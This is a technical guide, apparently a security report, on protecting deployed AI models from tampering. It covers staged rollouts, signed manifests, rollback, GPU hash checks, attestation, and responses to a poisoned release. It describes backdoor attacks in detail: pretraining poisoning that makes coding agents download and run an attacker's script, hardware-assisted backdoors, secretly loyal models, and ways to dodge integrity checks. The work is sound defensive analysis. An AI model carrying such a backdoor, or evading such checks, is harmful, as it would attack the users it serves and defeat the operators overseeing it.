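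In a guide on ordinary software, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) suggests that companies could offer "Stable" and "Early Access" groups so that customers can choose how soon to receive new features based on their tolerance for risk. Banks and hospitals would probably choose the stable group, so a backdoor aimed at them would not encounter their traffic until the end of the rollout, and the earlier steps could miss it. To test the model on their requests sooner, the operator can include their traffic in shadow running, if their contracts allow it to copy those requests.

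No stage helps much against an attacker who types in a secret phrase, because they can wait until version 41 serves everyone.

### Delay and urgent fixes

A three-week rollout also delays repairs. Suppose version 41 is in full use and leaks private data in 100 requests a day. If a new version fixes the leak, following the full schedule would allow about 2,100 more leaks. CISA advises companies to consider releasing urgent security fixes at a different speed from routine updates. It also warns that customers who stay on older versions to avoid new bugs may miss important security fixes.

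The operator should first try to stop the leak without new weights, by blocking the requests that cause it or returning to version 40. Swanda and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at Cisco. When a new attack appears, the company quickly releases a rule that recognises its text, and retrains the detection model later. They consider a rule safer to release quickly because its effects are more predictable, whereas a retrained model may start blocking requests it used to allow. The rules still go through two test environments before a gradual release to customers.

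When only new weights can fix the problem, a short canary is still worthwhile. In four hours at 1%, the new version answers about 17,000 requests. A fault that affects one request in 100 would appear about 170 times, and the wait would allow only about 17 more leaks. The chance of receiving a trigger that appears in one request in a million is less than 2%. A short canary therefore keeps most of a longer one's protection against common faults but almost none of its protection against rare backdoors.

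An attacker might cause the emergency, so the two people in operations should have to sign the shortened plan. That way, the automated service can't declare an emergency by itself. The operator should also start the week of shadow running as soon as the fix is in service. CISA recommends an emergency stop that can halt any rollout.

Frequent releases can also make canaries overlap. Google strongly advises running only one at a time, because overlapping canaries can affect each other's results and make the system harder to understand in a crisis. Our operator's live stages take 12 days before full use, so weekly releases would overlap. The operator could release every two weeks instead, but each release would then combine more changes, making a fault harder to trace. While version 41 is in its canary, version 42 can still go through its waiting period and shadow running, because it doesn't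 serve users in either stage.

### Returning to an earlier model

The operator must be able to go back to version 40 without letting an attacker do the same. Uptane makes the usual check on version numbers and also refuses files with a lower release counter. Its deployment guide describes two ways for a manufacturer to return to older software on purpose.

The manufacturer can leave the release counter unchanged, so that a vehicle accepts any compatible version that the image repository still lists. This is convenient, but someone who breaks into the Director can then install an old version with known flaws. The guide advises against leaving the counter unchanged. The better method is to raise the old file's counter, which requires the image repository's offline keys. This takes longer because people have to retrieve those keys, but the Director can't raise the counter alone.

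For our operator, this means reissuing version 40 under a new number. If version 41 turns out to be faulty before version 42 exists, the person on call first stops version 41 and activates version 40 as the approved fallback. The signers then create version 42 from version 40's weights and other files, changing only the release file, which gets the new number and a later expiry date. At least three of them sign the new manifest. The weight files keep their old hashes, so servers that still have version 40 on disk can reuse them instead of downloading 140 GB again. Since all users had version 40 until recently, the operations team can reasonably plan a much faster rollout than for a new model.

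Once a server has accepted version 42, its version check rejects the original manifests for versions 40 and 41, so an attacker can't reuse either one. It rejects version 40's manifest even though that manifest lists the same weights as version 42's. The next new model becomes version 43, and the signers leave the old fallback out of its manifest.

The operator should still keep the approved fallback, because reissuing requires at least three signers and may take hours. The fallback can fail if version 40's manifest has expired, so the signers should check its expiry date whenever they approve a new release. They should also limit the number of old versions available. Uptane's guide recommends removing obsolete files from the approved list, so that someone who breaks into the Director has fewer flawed versions to choose from.

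Adapters complicate the return because each adapter's manifest contains the root hash of its main model. Version 42 has a new root hash because its release file has changed, so servers would reject version 40's adapters even though they fit the weights, and the operator has to reissue the adapters' manifests too. With twenty adapters, this is a lot of signing during an incident, so the operator should rehearse the procedure and prepare the adapter manifests together with version 42's manifest.

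## Checking that the running model is the approved one

The example operator's servers checked their copies of version 41 in staging, at least three weeks before the model came into full use. Anyone who gained administrator rights on a server in the meantime could have replaced a weight file on its disk, and the server would have loaded the replacement at its next restart. Staging makes the directory read-only, but an administrator can undo that.

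### The gap between check and use

A file can change between the time a program checks it and the time a program uses it, a problem security engineers call "time of check to time of use". Spoczynski and Melara (2025) explain in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that on AI servers this gap continues after the file is read from disk. The server's general-purpose processor (CPU) usually computes the hash, and the weights then move to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. An attacker with access to GPU memory, or to the connection between the processors, can alter the weights after the CPU has checked them.

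Spoczynski and Melara's sample code hashes a model file, then opens the file again to load the model, so an attacker could swap the file between the two reads. Unless the caller supplies signers' keys, the code also marks the file as verified without comparing its hash with anything. A server should read each file once, hash those bytes in memory and load the same bytes.

An attacker can also leave the approved files alone and change which model answers. Users request a model by name, such as "coding model", and a gateway forwards the request to a server. An attacker who edits the gateway's settings could send the request to an old version or a different model. The gateway should look up the name in the signed allowlist, use only servers that report the matching root hash, and record that hash with every answer.

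| When the operator checks | What the check catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| While a server reads the files | Changes on disk since staging | Changes in memory afterwards |
| Once the weights are in GPU memory | Changes on disk, during loading or on the way to the GPU | Changes while the model runs |
| At intervals while the model runs | Altered weights that are still in memory | Changes that an attacker reverses before the next check |
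| When the gateway forwards a request | Requests sent to the wrong model | A server that reports a false hash |

The hashes in the manifest can't be used to check GPU memory, because the server rearranges the weights as it loads them. It may split each layer across several GPUs or merge an adapter into the main weights. The testing team therefore has to load the approved bundle on a trusted machine with the same settings, hash the weights on each GPU, and give those hashes to the signers as a second list.

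### What repeated checks cost

A server that reads and hashes 140 GB at 2 GB a second takes 70 seconds. All 1,000 servers can work at once, so checking the fleet also takes 70 seconds, although it uses about 19 hours of server time. A server has to read the files at a restart anyway, so hashing them as they arrive adds little time.

Rereading the model files from disk every hour would keep the disk busy about 2% of the time. It would also check the wrong copy, because users' answers come from the copy in GPU memory. A daily disk check is still worth running, since it can find a replaced file before the next restart.

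How often to check GPU memory depends on how many bad answers the operator can accept. Each server answers about 10,000 requests a day. If an attacker alters one server at a random moment, an hourly check finds the change after 30 minutes on average, or about 200 answers. A check every 30 seconds, the interval in one of Spoczynski and Melara's sample commands, finds it after about two answers. The checks should come at unpredictable times, or the attacker can restore the original weights just before each one. They should also cover the chat template, the server settings and the list of attached adapters, because attaching an adapter to a running model doesn't change the main weights.

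### Hashing on the GPU

Checking every 30 seconds is practical only if the GPU hashes its own memory. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a program that does this. An ordinary hash function processes a file in order, so the thousands of small processors in a GPU can't share the work. Sentry splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes the blocks in parallel. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains, which forms a structure called a Merkle tree. For 140 GB, it would start with about 17 million blocks and need 25 rounds of pairing. The final hash differs from an ordinary hash of the same data, so the signers have to sign it separately.

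Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on five models with between 60 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Using SHA-3, which is slow on CPUs, a workstation GPU hashed the largest model up to 269 times as fast as the CPU did. The speedup was smaller for SHA-256, the usual choice for manifests, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. The best result was about 30 times on the same GPU and 52 times on a data-centre GPU. The CPU program also hashed the data sequentially, although the test machine had 64 cores, so a parallel CPU program would narrow the gap.

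The CPU needed up to 26 seconds to hash the largest model, which took up 8.6 GB. If that time was for SHA-3, the GPU took about 0.1 seconds. Four such cards holding 35 GB each would then check our operator's model in about 0.4 seconds. Nobody has measured this, however, and the server may answer more slowly during the check. Memory is not an obstacle, because the fastest version of Sentry needed only 54 MB of extra space for the 8.6 GB model. A simpler version copied the whole model first.

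These speeds exclude the time to read the model from storage. With a disk that delivers 2 GB a second, loading version 41 takes 70 seconds however fast the GPU hashes. Sentry would help the operator most when the weights are already in memory.

That goes beyond what Gan and Ghodsi claim for Sentry. Their threat model covers tampering at any point before the weights reach GPU memory, including by insiders like the intern who sabotaged ByteDance's internal models. They assume that the machine running the check is secure. An intruder who controls that machine could make the program report a match without hashing anything. Sentry can also sign models, but it copies the private key into GPU memory to do this, so the operator should use it only for checking and leave the signing keys on the signers' own devices.

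Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose a similar system, built first for Intel's GPUs. They write that it cuts the time to verify a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, and elsewhere that it takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. Both can be true only if the second figure excludes the time to transfer the model to the GPU. They give the connection's speed as 32 GB a second, so transferring 100 GB takes at least three seconds. Their scaling results describe trends, such as near-linear gains from adding GPUs, but include no timings, so Sentry's measurements are a better guide to speed.

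One method for checking models that don't fit in GPU memory loads and hashes the model one piece at a time, freeing the memory after each piece. The server then has to load every piece again to run the model. An attacker can change the files before it does, so the check doesn't guarantee that the running model is the approved one.

Spoczynski and Melara's threat model is more demanding than Sentry's. They distrust the server's operating system, its storage and any connection outside the protected hardware, and trust the CPU, the GPU and the certificate authorities. But they list tamper-proof checking and hardware attestation as future features that depend on Intel's TDX Connect, a planned secure link between CPU and GPU. Until hardware attestation can verify the checking program, their system is no safer than Sentry on a server that an intruder controls.

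### Hardware attestation

Attestation lets a remote machine confirm what a server has loaded without trusting the server's administrators. The server needs a CPU that can set aside memory the host operating system can't read or change. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* names Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP as suitable CPU technologies, and pairs them with a GPU that protects its own memory and can also attest. For version 41, the process could have four steps.

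1. **Measurement.** As the protected environment starts, each component hashes the next one before running it. The processor combines the hashes in a register that software can extend but not overwrite: new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component). The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order. The serving program then adds the root hash of the model bundle in the same way.
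2. **Signed statement.** The server asks the operator's key service for the key that decrypts the weights. The service replies with a fresh random number. The processor signs the number and the register's value with a private key that never leaves the chip. Because the number is new each time, an attacker can't reuse an old statement.
3. **Comparison.** The key service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It then compares the value with the one it expects for the approved software and a model on the allowlist.
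4. **Key release.** If everything matches, the service sends the decryption key in a form that only the measured software can read. The server decrypts the weights into protected memory and checks them against the manifest as it does so.

In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's owner sets the approved measurements, and the weights can be read only inside the measured environment. This suits an operator that rents its servers. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes the model's owner, the data's owner and the company that provides the computers, and attestation lets the two owners check that company.

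Adding the model's root hash in step 1 is essential because without it, the statement would show that approved software is running but not which model it has loaded. The expected values need the same protection as the allowlist.

Withholding the decryption key protects the weights from thieves, but it doesn't stop a server from running a different model, because an attacker who brings their own unencrypted model doesn't need the key. The operator should therefore also withhold, in the same way, the key that a server needs to read users' requests. A server with the wrong model could then start up but couldn't read any requests.

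Attestation also describes only what the server loaded. If an attacker later exploits a bug in the approved serving program and edits the weights in memory, the start-up statement remains valid. The operator therefore still needs the interval checks and can run the checking program inside the protected environment so that the host's administrators can't alter it. The operator should also disable runtime adapter loading or have the serving program measure each adapter before attaching it.

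### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the user's own device requires this proof. The system handles requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple introduced it in 2024, mainly to keep users' data private, even from its own staff.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, each server can run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server. Nobody can add code while the server is running, and administrators have no remote login. Apple records the measurements of the code in a public transparency log. Before a device sends a request, it checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the log. Any other machines that handle the request on its way can't read it.

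Apple also promises to publish every production build of the software within 90 days of logging it, or when the related updates are released, if that is sooner. Researchers can download the builds and run them on a Mac. As with Sigstore's log, a build aimed at a few users would leave a public record.

It is less clear whether the log covers model weights. Apple writes that code and "model assets" on a server have the same integrity protection, which should prevent someone from editing the weights on disk. But it promises to log the measurements of "all code", and its list of what it will publish mentions the operating system, applications and executables, not weights. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers outsiders "demonstration models" to experiment with. A list of topics from Apple's security guide, captured by ConductAtlas, includes "cloud-distributed assets" that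 help manage a server after it starts. The weights may still be in the log, but these documents give a user good grounds for confidence in the software and no clear way to confirm which weights produced an answer.

Our operator can avoid this ambiguity by putting the model's root hash in both the attestation and the log. A published hash doesn't reveal the weights.

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, describe servers that combine Intel TDX with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Google's own security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised. Stealing one manufacturer's attestation key would therefore not be enough to fake the proof. Apple planned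 to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

### What customers can tell from outside

Most AI services give customers no such proof. Google launched Private AI Compute, its private cloud service, after an outside auditor had validated the design, and left further attestation for later. An audit is useful evidence about a design, but customers can't use it to check which model answered them.

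A customer without attestation can only study the answers. Asking the model for its name is useless, because the operator's standing instructions can make it give any name. It is better to send a fixed set of questions and compare the results with those of the genuine model. Suppose the genuine model gets a fraction p of the questions right and a cheaper substitute gets q. To keep both false alarms and missed substitutions at 5%, the customer needs about

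n = 1.645² × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)²

questions. If p is 60% and q is 50%, n is about 265, which is cheap. But if the provider sends only one request in ten to the substitute, the overall score falls to just 59%, and the customer needs about 26,000 questions. The provider could also recognise the test questions and always send those to the genuine model.

The customer also needs a reliable value for p. For an open-weight model, they can run their own copy, though differences in quantisation or server settings can change even an honest service's answers. For a private model, they have only its past answers, so they can notice a change but can't tell whether the operator approved it.

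Comparing the running model's output distribution with the approved model's can expose a provider that saves money by using a weaker model. The comparison is nearly useless against a backdoor, because the two distributions are practically equal until the trigger appears. Customers who care about poisoning should ask for an attestation that includes the model's root hash.

### Altered chips

Every check so far relies on the processor calculating correctly. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that breaks this assumption by splitting a backdoor between the model and the chip. The study covers image classifiers on the custom chips used in cars and in small devices such as cameras.

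The attacker changes the weights of at most three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when an image contains the trigger, a small square. On its own, the model still classifies the image correctly, because those values barely affect the later layers. A tiny circuit hidden in the chip monitors the neurons, reading as little as one bit from each. When the values are high, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen label until it is the highest.

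On altered hardware, the single-neuron version succeeded on 100% of the images with the trigger, across four standard image collections. Without the hidden circuits, the same model gave the attacker's label at most 0.6% of the time. The largest drop in accuracy on normal images ranged from 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the collection. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the three-neuron version succeeded around 95% of the time, and two detectors of poisoned models, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, found nothing. They look for inputs that make the model misbehave, and this model doesn't misbehave without the altered hardware.

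HAMLOCK doesn't defeat hashing completely, because it still needs altered weights. In one scenario, a customer trains a clean model and the chip's manufacturer edits it. A hash of the weights on the finished device would expose the edit, but Amgain and colleagues consider this check practically impossible on hardware returned by a manufacturer. A compromised chip could also report the original model's hash. In the other scenario, the customer downloads a model that the attacker has already edited, so the running model's hash matches the approved one.

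Amgain and colleagues call the hidden circuits undetectable, arguing that they are too small to stand out from normal manufacturing variation. They didn't run any hardware tests. They estimated the extra area and power with chip-design software, and the lowest figures were 0.01%. Help Net Security reports that one design used a few percent more power, which a careful tester might notice.

The study also excludes ordinary CPUs and GPUs, so it gives our operator no direct evidence about its own servers. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that he expects the method to also work for language models on custom chips, and that his group is working on this. He recommends inspecting finished chips and monitoring models while they run.

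To guard against hardware tampering, Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, inspects the server again when it reaches the data centre, and has an outside observer monitor the process. It has also had Ernst & Young examine its controls over this kind of set-up work for the year to April 2026 (Apple, 2026). These steps make it harder to swap or add components, but photographs would probably not reveal a few extra gates inside a chip. Attestation wouldn't reveal them either, since the chip could report its software correctly and still alter the results.

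The operator can instead compare the outputs of chips from different manufacturers. If it reruns a random 1% of its requests on another manufacturer's chips, each use of a trigger has a 1% chance of being rerun, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred uses will be. Rounding differences will change some answers harmlessly, so staff would have to look for large disagreements, such as a tool call that appears on only one machine.

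## Containing a poisoned model that passed every check

Suppose version 41 has accurate training records and five valid signatures, the staging tests found nothing wrong, and all 1,000 servers are running the approved weights. The model may still contain a backdoor, so the operator has to limit what a poisoned model could do and prepare to respond if it finds a backdoor in a deployed model.

### Routes to a valid signature

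Poisoning training data requires the least access. Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained it on only clean data to carry out tasks by typing commands. The trigger was a file path containing "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a victim's machine. The planted response was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address.

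The researchers gave each model 32 tries at each of about 1,000 requests containing such a path and counted an attack as successful if any try produced the command. With the more effective kind of poison, attacks succeeded on 13.1% of requests for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The success rate for a single try is lower, but for the largest model it must have averaged at least about 8%. The poisoned models never produced the command on a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks, and their average scores on general tests after pretraining were within one point of an unpoisoned model's.

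The more effective poison put the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software fix, so a filter for fake conversations would miss it. The 0.1% dose is 100 million tokens, far more than the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model. But the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

Signers can also knowingly approve a poisoned model. Requiring signatures from three of the five signers is a good defence against bribery, because the attacker has to approach three people and any of them might report it. It does little against someone with power over all five, such as a government or their manager, so the operator should make sure that no manager is in charge of three or more signers.

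Senior staff may be able to act without the signers. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (May 2026), Banerjee writes that executives and technical leads can reach the training systems directly and bypass monitoring. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each deployment and that a log records who approved it, what tests they ran and how the model should behave. Exceptions need the same approvals and records, because if one executive can waive a test or add a signer in an emergency, an attacker only has to corrupt that executive.

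An attacker can also corrupt the test tools. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor into a constitutional classifier, a filter that developers train on written rules about what to block. The filter otherwise worked nearly as well as before, so testers could miss the change. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known poison in the training data to see whether the data filters catch it. This exposes a broken filter, but a filter with a backdoor would pass the test because it would catch the planted samples and let through only those with the attacker's trigger. The operator should hash and sign its scanners as it does its models, and use scanners from more than one source.

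An AI system that helps to build its successor could also pass on poisoning without scheming. In a shorter essay on the same subject, Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model, as they normally do when an operator trains version 41 on text from version 40. A preference for owls is much simpler than a backdoor, so the experiment doesn't prove that backdoors spread this way, but it is a good reason to follow Banerjee and Aarne's advice to record which model wrote each synthetic example.

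### Poisoned data or altered weights

Banerjee and Aarne treat data poisoning as the main route of attack because outsiders can attempt it and it leaves no obvious mark in the finished weights. They also argue that filters can't remove enough of the poison. In their example, a model with five trillion parameters is trained on 100 trillion tokens, and they assume that 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens, would be enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter removes 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to publish a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data. This calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model far larger than any researchers have tested. It also assumes that a fixed share of the poison always gets through, whereas a filter that catches one poisoned document would probably catch many similar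 ones. But real filters also discard clean text, which limits how strict a developer can make them.

Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes to the weights a lower priority because performance checks should reveal them. The exception is a swap of the whole model, which calls for signed hashes. On this view, signing does not protect against the main route of attack.

Performance checks may not catch Lazarus or the attack on gated memory, since both left performance almost unchanged. Comparing the weights with a saved copy would reveal either edit, but Banerjee writes that he wouldn't be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped even the simpler performance checks.

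A signed hash exposes tampering only if the attacker changes the model after the operator has taken its first trusted hash. It then exposes an edit to seven neurons as reliably as a swap of the whole model.

It is unclear from real attacks which route is more common. Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in an attack, according to Help Net Security. Banerjee's clearest example of poisoned pretraining data was accidental. xAI trained Grok 4 on posts full of Pliny the Liberator's jailbreaks, after which typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove the model's safety limits. Banerjee also discusses Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites that have published millions of articles aimed at AI companies' web crawlers, but he found no good evidence that these articles had changed any model's behaviour through training.

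A developer that trains on public text should still defend against poisoned data first, because so many people can tamper with that text. An operator that downloads a stranger's compressed model should worry at least as much about edited weights, since the stranger can edit them before anyone computes a hash.

### Banerjee's case for the defenders

In his May 2026 article, Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, though he stresses that the defence still isn't easy. His five reasons are more convincing in the case of a large AI company with a disloyal employee than in our operator's case.

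He suggests that defenders may learn how to find an installed loyalty by running the attack themselves and studying the traces it leaves. He calls this a weak claim, but the detector for Lazarus, which learned from edited models, is an example. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* raises the opposite possibility, that attackers who can repeatedly test their work against a company's audits may have a very strong advantage. In that case, companies should keep some audit details secret.

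Banerjee also expects attackers inside AI companies to have an automated AI researcher do the work. They would have to give it instructions in plain language, so the company could catch them by monitoring employees' chats. Such monitoring doesn't help against an outsider who poisons a model on their own computers.

Banerjee also argues that models from different companies can check each other's work because they are unlikely to share a loyalty. That is less certain for a backdoor from the public web, because several companies may collect the same poisoned pages. He also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the others, which would leave no equal to check its models.

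He adds that a company that catches an attacker can lock them out and retrain with more confidence, although this is harder when the attacker is a state. It is also harder when the attacker posts poisoned text anonymously.

The people a model might secretly favour are few enough that auditors can test it for each one. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority names, or 500 to 2,000 more if the list includes all the technical insiders. At 1,000 test prompts each, 25 names would take 25,000 prompts. But in the audits of models that favoured a politician, detection remained low even when the auditors knew the politician's name, and a criminal's data-stealing backdoor may not favour any named person.

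### Limiting the damage

The damage from a backdoor depends mainly on what the model can reach. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in isolation, restricting their outgoing network traffic, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions.

Suppose a customer asks version 41 to fix a failing test, and a server name in the test's output triggers a command to download a script that steals passwords. Each control interferes with a different part of the attack:

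- With narrow permissions, version 41 can edit that one project but can't read the customer's passwords.
- Isolated execution confines the command to a temporary environment that contains only a copy of the project.
- The network rules let that environment contact only a short list of addresses, so the download fails.
- If version 41 asks to change the permissions or contact a new address, a person has to approve it.

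The program that carries out the model's tool calls has to enforce these limits. A standing instruction not to contact strangers is no protection, because a poisoned model can ignore it.

A planted command also has to be in a format that this program recognises. Zeng and colleagues trained one edit to produce a harmful command in the formats of several agent programs. The edited model produced the complete command in 75% and 26% of cases for two formats used in training, and in 40% for one that wasn't. An unusual format might therefore reduce the risk, but the operator shouldn't rely on it.

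Human approval works only for a small number of actions. If 1% of our operator's ten million daily requests needed approval and each check took 30 seconds, the operator would need about 100 people working eight-hour days. It is more practical for customers to approve only a few kinds of action by their own models, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. They should see the exact action that the program is about to carry out, because a poisoned model's description of it could be false.

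Blocked actions are also good evidence. In the rollout example, monitoring caught half of the harmful actions, so an average of two occurred by the time the team noticed. If the network rules instead block nine out of ten attempts and every block raises an alert, an average of 0.11 harmful actions get through before the first alert. This works only if someone reads the alerts and the rules rarely block harmless traffic.

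None of these controls stops harm that the model does through its answers, such as insecure code that a customer copies into a product. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and have staff use one to check another's work. Our operator could similarly have another company's model review the code that version 41 writes. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend monitoring the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. This would probably help little against Lazarus, which needs no suspicious reasoning before the command.

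### Responding to a poisoned release

Suppose a customer discovers, 30 days after version 41 came into full use, that it has sent a file to a stranger. The operator should respond in this order:

1. **Withdraw version 41.** The person on call adds its root hash to the stop list, which removes it from the allowlist, and orders every server to stop using it. The order is necessary because the allowlist only prevents servers from loading a model, not from continuing to run one.
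2. **Return to a model from before the suspected compromise.** The approved fallback, version 40, is the fastest choice. Until the team knows when the poison entered, version 40 should run without tools that can send data or execute code.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** Before all the servers load version 40, the team copies the GPU memory of a few of them, because loading a new model overwrites it. The team also saves the bundle, the logs, the training data and the provenance statements in storage that nobody can alter, and isolates any suspect build machines without wiping them.
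4. **Trace what came from version 41.** The team searches the provenance statements for every adapter, compressed copy or newer model that lists its hash, and every dataset that includes its answers. It then repeats the search for each model it finds.
5. **Replace keys if the evidence points to a stolen or misused key.** If the poison came through the training data and the signers acted honestly, new keys achieve nothing.
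6. **Retrain if the data are suspect.** The team removes the bad data and starts from a model that never learned from them. As Microsoft notes, further safety training may leave a backdoor in place.

Tracing the answers is the largest job. Version 41 gave about 314 million answers during its rollout and the 30 days of full use. The gateway recorded the model's root hash with each one, so the team can list the answers, but there are too many to read. The team should start with answers that led to actions, such as emails and commands, and with code that customers put into use. Once the team knows the trigger, it can search the logs for matching requests, if the operator still has the logs. If the trigger appears in one request in a million, the search would find about 314 answers.

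Without such records, customers may have to distrust everything the model produced. Banerjee describes a fictional attack in which a company discovers after nine months that its popular coding model has been adding security flaws to American software. Companies rewrite years of work because they can't tell the safe code from the rest. With a record of which model wrote each piece of code, they would at least know which code to check.

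Banerjee suggests finding the trigger by running the whole training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. Processing text takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so this would cost about $300 for version 41's last update and $400,000 for the pretraining example, plus the cost of generating answers. The method works only if the operator kept the real training data and can recognise the bad behaviour. It may miss triggers that the model learned by generalising from other examples.

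### Why version 40 may have the same backdoor

The operator trained version 41 from version 40, so version 41 may have inherited a backdoor from version 40 or its open-weight parent. If an intruder has been adding poisoned examples to a dataset since March and the operator notices in November, about 17 fortnightly releases could be affected, starting around version 25. The operator would then have to go back to version 24.

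The operator can prepare for this by archiving every release, which takes less than four terabytes a year. The archive should stay off the allowlist so that an attacker can't choose from its contents. To use version 24 again, the signers reissue it under a new number.

Testing an old checkpoint may not show whether it is safe. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the models hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. With the largest model, it worked on 92.0% of requests after the first round of clean fine-tuning, and on 91.3% and 92.7% after the two remaining stages. All the poison was already in the pretrained model, but an operator that tested only that checkpoint could have declared it clean and then made the attack work by fine-tuning the model. The operator should instead fine-tune a copy in the usual way and test the result.

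If the open-weight parent model is suspect, going back to an earlier fine-tuned version doesn't help. The operator then needs a model from another developer. Keeping a tested and signed one in reserve is expensive, and its answers will differ from version 41's, but without it the operator may have to choose between running a poisoned model and shutting down the service.

### Questions for an assessor

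An assessor should pick a past release at random and ask for its evidence, so that the operator can't prepare one perfect example. They should also ask to see each control reject something, in a real case or in a drill.

| Entry point | Control | Evidence to ask for | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Hashed snapshots, approval of changes by two people, filters | Dataset hashes, the log of changes, and filter results on planted poison | Poison that looks like ordinary text; data that nobody recorded |
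| Operator's own weights, before signing | A hash as soon as training ends, and a comparison with the parent | The time of the first hash, and a list of the neurons that changed most | Edits before the first hash; backdoors spread over many weights |
| Open-weight parent | Signed original files, scans, and tests after fine-tuning | The publisher's signature, and the scan results with known blind spots | Poison from the publisher or its training data |
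| Signing step | Three of five keys, with each signer computing the hash separately | A drill in which signers refused a false hash, and a list of who manages them | Collusion, or pressure on several signers at once |
| Storage and transport | Signature, version and hash checks on every server | Logs of servers rejecting altered, outdated and extra files | Withheld updates, until the signed files expire |
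| Conversion | A repeat on a second machine, and tests of the quantised model | Two matching hashes, and a test report that names the quantised bundle | An original built to misbehave only after quantisation |
| Loading and running | Attestation, memory checks at random times, no runtime adapter loading | A fresh attestation with the model's root hash, and a drill with an altered server | Changes that an attacker reverses between checks; altered chips |
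| Test tools | Signed scanners from more than one source | Results on models with known backdoors | A scanner with a backdoor of its own |
| Senior staff | No exceptions on one person's authority | The log of exceptions, with at least two names for each | Executives who control both the approvers and the log |
| AI agents that help with training | Separate accounts without access to keys, approved data or test tools | Each agent's permissions and logs, and the source of all synthetic data | Hidden traits that pass through harmless-looking data |
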